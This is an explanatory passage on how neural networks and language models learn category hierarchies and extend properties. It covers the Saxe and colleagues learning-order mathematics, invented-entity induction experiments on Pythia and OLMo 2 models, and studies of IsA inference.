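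The network learns broad distinctions first because its representations of the eight things start out alike. While they remain alike, a change that helps it predict that canaries move also helps with robins, salmon and sunfish. A change that helps it predict that canaries fly makes the same prediction for salmon worse, so training on the next fact about salmon largely reverses that change. A property's frequency matters much less. "Yellow" is true of three of the eight things and "wings" of only two, but the network learns that canaries have wings before it learns that they are yellow, because wings go together with feathers and flying.

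One limitation is that the features were largely hand-coded, as Gureckis points out in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* (2003). The researchers chose properties that form a hierarchy, although they didn't put in the hierarchy itself.

### The mathematics of four items

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the order of learning for a simpler network, which has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds. One of their examples uses a table like this, where 1 means the item has the property.

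| | CANARY | SALMON | OAK | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into four patterns. One treats all the items alike, and the other three each contrast some items with others. Each pattern has a strength, s. In this table, for any item in the pattern, s² equals the item's own three properties, plus the number it shares with each other item on the same side of the contrast, minus the number it shares with each item on the other side.

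| Pattern | s² | s | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Animals against plants | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Canary against salmon | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1.00 | 6.9 |

The learning times come from an equation for a, the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far:

τ × (rate of change of a) = 2a(s − a)

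Here τ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The rate depends on a itself because there are two layers. The first layer gains little by passing on a distinction that the second doesn't yet use, and the second can't use a distinction that the first doesn't pass on. Learning therefore starts slowly and then speeds up, and it speeds up sooner for stronger patterns. The time a pattern takes to grow from a tiny starting value ε to almost its full strength is about

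t = (τ ÷ s) × ln(s ÷ ε)

The table uses τ = 1 and ε = 0.001. With only one layer of weights, the times would not be divided by s. They would be 7.9, 7.5, 6.9 and 6.9, so the network would learn broad and fine distinctions at almost the same time.

The next table shows what the two-layer network would predict if it finished learning each pattern before starting the next. The last two columns show how far it would extend a new property of canaries.

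| Patterns learned so far | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Oak flies | New property extended to salmon | New property extended to oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| … and animals against plants | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| … and canary against salmon | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The prediction that salmon can fly rises to 0.5 before it falls to 0, although no training example supported it. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's claim that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience.

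To calculate the last two columns, suppose the network learns the new property by changing only the weights that lead to it. The amount it extends from the canary to another item is then

(h of canary · h of other item) ÷ (h of canary · h of canary)

where h is an item's internal representation and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. As the representations move apart, the network extends the property less widely, and children's inferences also tend to become more specific with age. The formula contains similarity and nothing else. A network can thus show the pattern that Osherson found in people, with robins a better basis for conclusions about sparrows than about ostriches, without storing that any of them is a bird.

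These equations hold only for a network that starts with almost no knowledge. Saxe and colleagues warn that learning can proceed very differently in a network that already has a lot of knowledge, as a language model does before it is trained on a new hierarchy.

### Eight invented entities

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka and colleagues tested whether language models also learn a hierarchy from shared properties. They took partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and continued training them on ordinary text with some invented facts mixed in.

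The facts are about eight entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". The entities form four pairs, and the pairs form two groups of four. All eight entities share two properties, the members of each group share two more, and the members of each pair share another two. Every entity therefore has six of these properties, and shares all six with its partner, four with the other two members of its group, and two with the remaining four entities. The sentences state only that an entity has a property, and none names a pair or a group or states that one thing is a kind of another.

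One entity also has a property of its own, the probe. In the paper's example, bisders "chubble bragely", but the training text has nothing about whether their partners, rupers, do too. Each of the six entities outside this pair has its own control property, such as "chubbles rourly". If the model has learned the pairs, it should assign "bragely" a higher probability than "rourly" after "ruper chubbles".

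Unlike COMPS, which keeps the property fixed and changes the concept, this test keeps the entity fixed and changes the property. A model could therefore succeed by favouring a common or short word, so Sobotka and colleagues made the probe and the controls appear equally often, share a verb, and end in adverbs with the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Each of these properties also appears with exactly one entity, so "bragely" has no obvious advantage except its link to the ruper's partner.

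The induction advantage measures how strongly a model prefers the probe. For one sentence frame, it is

log p(probe | ruper) − average of log p(control | ruper) over the six controls

and the final figure is the average over twelve frames, ten of which don't appear in the training text. Suppose a model gives the probe a probability of 0.10, the controls from the ruper's own group 0.05 each, and the other four controls 0.02 each. The natural logarithms are −2.3 for the probe and −3.6 for the average control, so the advantage in this frame is 1.3. If a second frame gave 0.7, the average of the two would be 1.0, which means the probe is about 2.7 times as probable as a typical control.

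The theory predicts that a property will spread most readily to the partner, less to the rest of the group and least to the other group. The induction advantage averages the last two as controls, so it can show that a model has learned the pairs but not that it has learned the groups.

### What the models learned

In the main experiments, invented facts appeared in four of the 32 passages in each of 5,000 training batches. As expected, the models gave the probe the highest probability for the bisder, which they had seen with it. For the ruper, they gave the probe a clearly higher probability than the controls. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text. Because the names, the probe and the controls remained, this is strong evidence that the shared properties caused the difference.

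Once the invented facts stopped appearing, the models lost both the facts and the induction advantage within a few hundred batches.

Training also changed the models' internal representations so that entities with more shared properties had more similar ones. A clustering program then arranged the eight entities into the correct tree for OLMo 2 1B and almost the correct one for Pythia 160M, which it had not done before training. The program always joins clusters two at a time, so it would have drawn a binary tree for any eight entities, but it could have put them in the wrong places. There are 315 ways to sort eight entities into pairs and pairs of pairs, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

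In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) noted that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur together in text. They proved that, in an idealised tree, this alone makes the main directions among word embeddings separate broad categories first and finer ones later. They found the same arrangement in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns only from which words occur near each other. A tree in the representations doesn't show that a model uses it to reason, but swaps like those described earlier could test whether it does.

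Models that had completed more of their original training generally developed a larger induction advantage. Sobotka and colleagues compared versions of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B from different stages of that training, and kept the learning rate (the size of each weight change) the same within each family. Saxe and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this result, because it assumes a network that starts with almost no knowledge. Perhaps a model that already handles sentences well has less to learn before it can compare the entities.

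### Why did larger models show less of the effect?

The induction advantage fell as models got larger, both in the Pythia family (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and between the two OLMo 2 models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models memorise each fact so quickly that they gain little from grouping the entities. A small model learns individual facts more slowly, so it gains more from what partners have in common.

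Two further results from the Pythia models fit this explanation. Larger models memorised the probe fact faster, and their induction advantage was already smaller during the first 1,000 batches. But model size could have caused each result separately. A better test would compare models of different sizes at the point where they have memorised the facts equally well. If the larger model still had a smaller advantage, faster memorisation could explain at most part of the difference.

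The small models are unlikely to differ because they lack storage. The hierarchy contains only 48 facts about shared properties (eight entities with six each), plus seven about the probe and controls. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that models of different sizes perform very similarly when the smallest one can easily store the data. The explanation must therefore depend on speed, as Sobotka and colleagues' version does.

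The learning rate may also have affected the comparison, because each model kept the rate from its original training. *TRAP* (2026) reports a misleading comparison of this kind, in which a model with a billion parameters seemed to memorise less than one with 70 million, but the larger model's learning rate was ten times lower. Developers usually train larger models at lower rates. If the larger models here had lower rates, that can't easily explain why they memorised faster, but it could have contributed to their weaker induction.

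Other studies suggest that fast memorisation need not prevent a model from finding a general pattern. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), small models learned a task from examples, some of which had wrong answers. For the examples with wrong answers, the early layers still computed the right answer, and later layers replaced it with the memorised wrong one. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that larger models at first predicted unseen test text better than smaller ones, but that their predictions then deteriorated faster. Both studies used reasoning tasks, so the results may not carry over to invented entities.

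Larger models might also have learned the tree without extending the probe to the ruper. Sobotka and colleagues clustered the representations of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, but not those of the largest models. If clustering shows the tree just as clearly in OLMo 2 7B, that model has learned the groups and treats the probe as an exception.

Sobotka and colleagues call it "correct" induction when a model extends a property to the partner, but nothing in the invented world makes it true that rupers chubble bragely. The models saw the bisder with this property in thousands of batches and never saw the ruper with it. They also saw six other properties that each belonged to a single entity. Someone given this evidence might reasonably conclude that the property belongs only to the bisder. The smaller advantage in larger models could therefore reflect a better reading of the evidence. To test this,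 researchers could include some properties that first appear with one partner and later turn out to be true of both.

Sobotka and colleagues also point out that developers normally train larger models on more data, whereas here models of every size received the same amount. The result therefore doesn't show that large models generalise less in practice.

### Replacing one hierarchy with another

In another experiment, the models first learned one hierarchy and then a second that put the same eight names into different groups. The induction advantage for the old groups disappeared. The new groups produced a smaller advantage than they did in models that had never learned the old ones.

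The second result is better evidence that the hierarchies interfere with each other. The first would probably have occurred even without interference, because the models also forgot a hierarchy when only ordinary text followed it. But they must have retained some of the old hierarchy, because its groups made the new ones harder to learn.

A prompt can also change how a model groups the entities. Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties alone and introduced the probe and controls only in the prompt. When the prompt repeated these sentences enough times, the models again extended the probe to the partner. In other prompts, the shared properties implied different pairs from those in training. As the prompt repeated these facts, the models came to favour the partner from the prompt over the one from training.

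This is convenient for someone whose product categories have changed since the model was trained. It also means that a misleading document could override a correct grouping. However, the models had learned the original grouping from a few thousand batches about eight made-up names. Their grouping of robins with other birds draws on far more text, so it might be harder to override.

### A small tree without penguins

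The invented hierarchy is much more regular than the one people use. Every group splits into two equal parts, and every property applies to all members of its group. Partners are identical except for the probe, whereas robins and sparrows share many properties but differ in many others. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or less regular hierarchy to weaken the effect but not reverse it. This seems plausible for typical members, but they haven't tested it.

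A bigger problem is that the experiment can't include atypical members, such as a counterpart to the penguin or the bee. A category in this experiment is only a set of entities that share properties, so category membership and similarity are the same thing. The experiment therefore can't show which one a model would rely on when they conflict. A future version could give every entity a category name and include an entity that has its category's name but few of the usual properties.

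The invented facts also appeared in training far more regularly than rare facts do in ordinary text. When Sobotka and colleagues tried a sparser schedule, the models didn't even memorise the facts. When batches were 32 times as large but contained the same number of invented passages, Pythia 160M still extended the probe more readily than the controls, but learned to do so more slowly.

### Learning from stated IsA links

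The conclusion about the ruper is reached by property induction, not inheritance, because the models had no IsA links to follow. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested inheritance with a hierarchy of 110 categories. Its structure came from real animals and objects, but the words were invented. If the text states that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, it follows that gruds are rony.

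The wrong answers used properties that the text gives to other things, so a model couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar phrase. Lampinen and colleagues either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, now several generations old, on documents containing the facts or put the documents in its prompt. The model was better at drawing such conclusions when the documents were in its prompt. Training worked better when the researchers first had a model write out inferences from the documents and added them to the training text.

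Similarity can help a model judge IsA links even when the text states them. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and has to judge whether eagles are a type of bird. If it has also learned that eagles have wings, it could get the answer from that association. To limit such help, they held back everything about some categories except the name of the broader category. These categories remained very hard for the model, and putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped.

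A held-back category is like the muffelet in that only its kind is given. The ruper has six known properties but no stated kind. A model can therefore do well on the ruper by comparing properties and still fail on the muffelet, which has no properties to compare until the model follows the IsA link.
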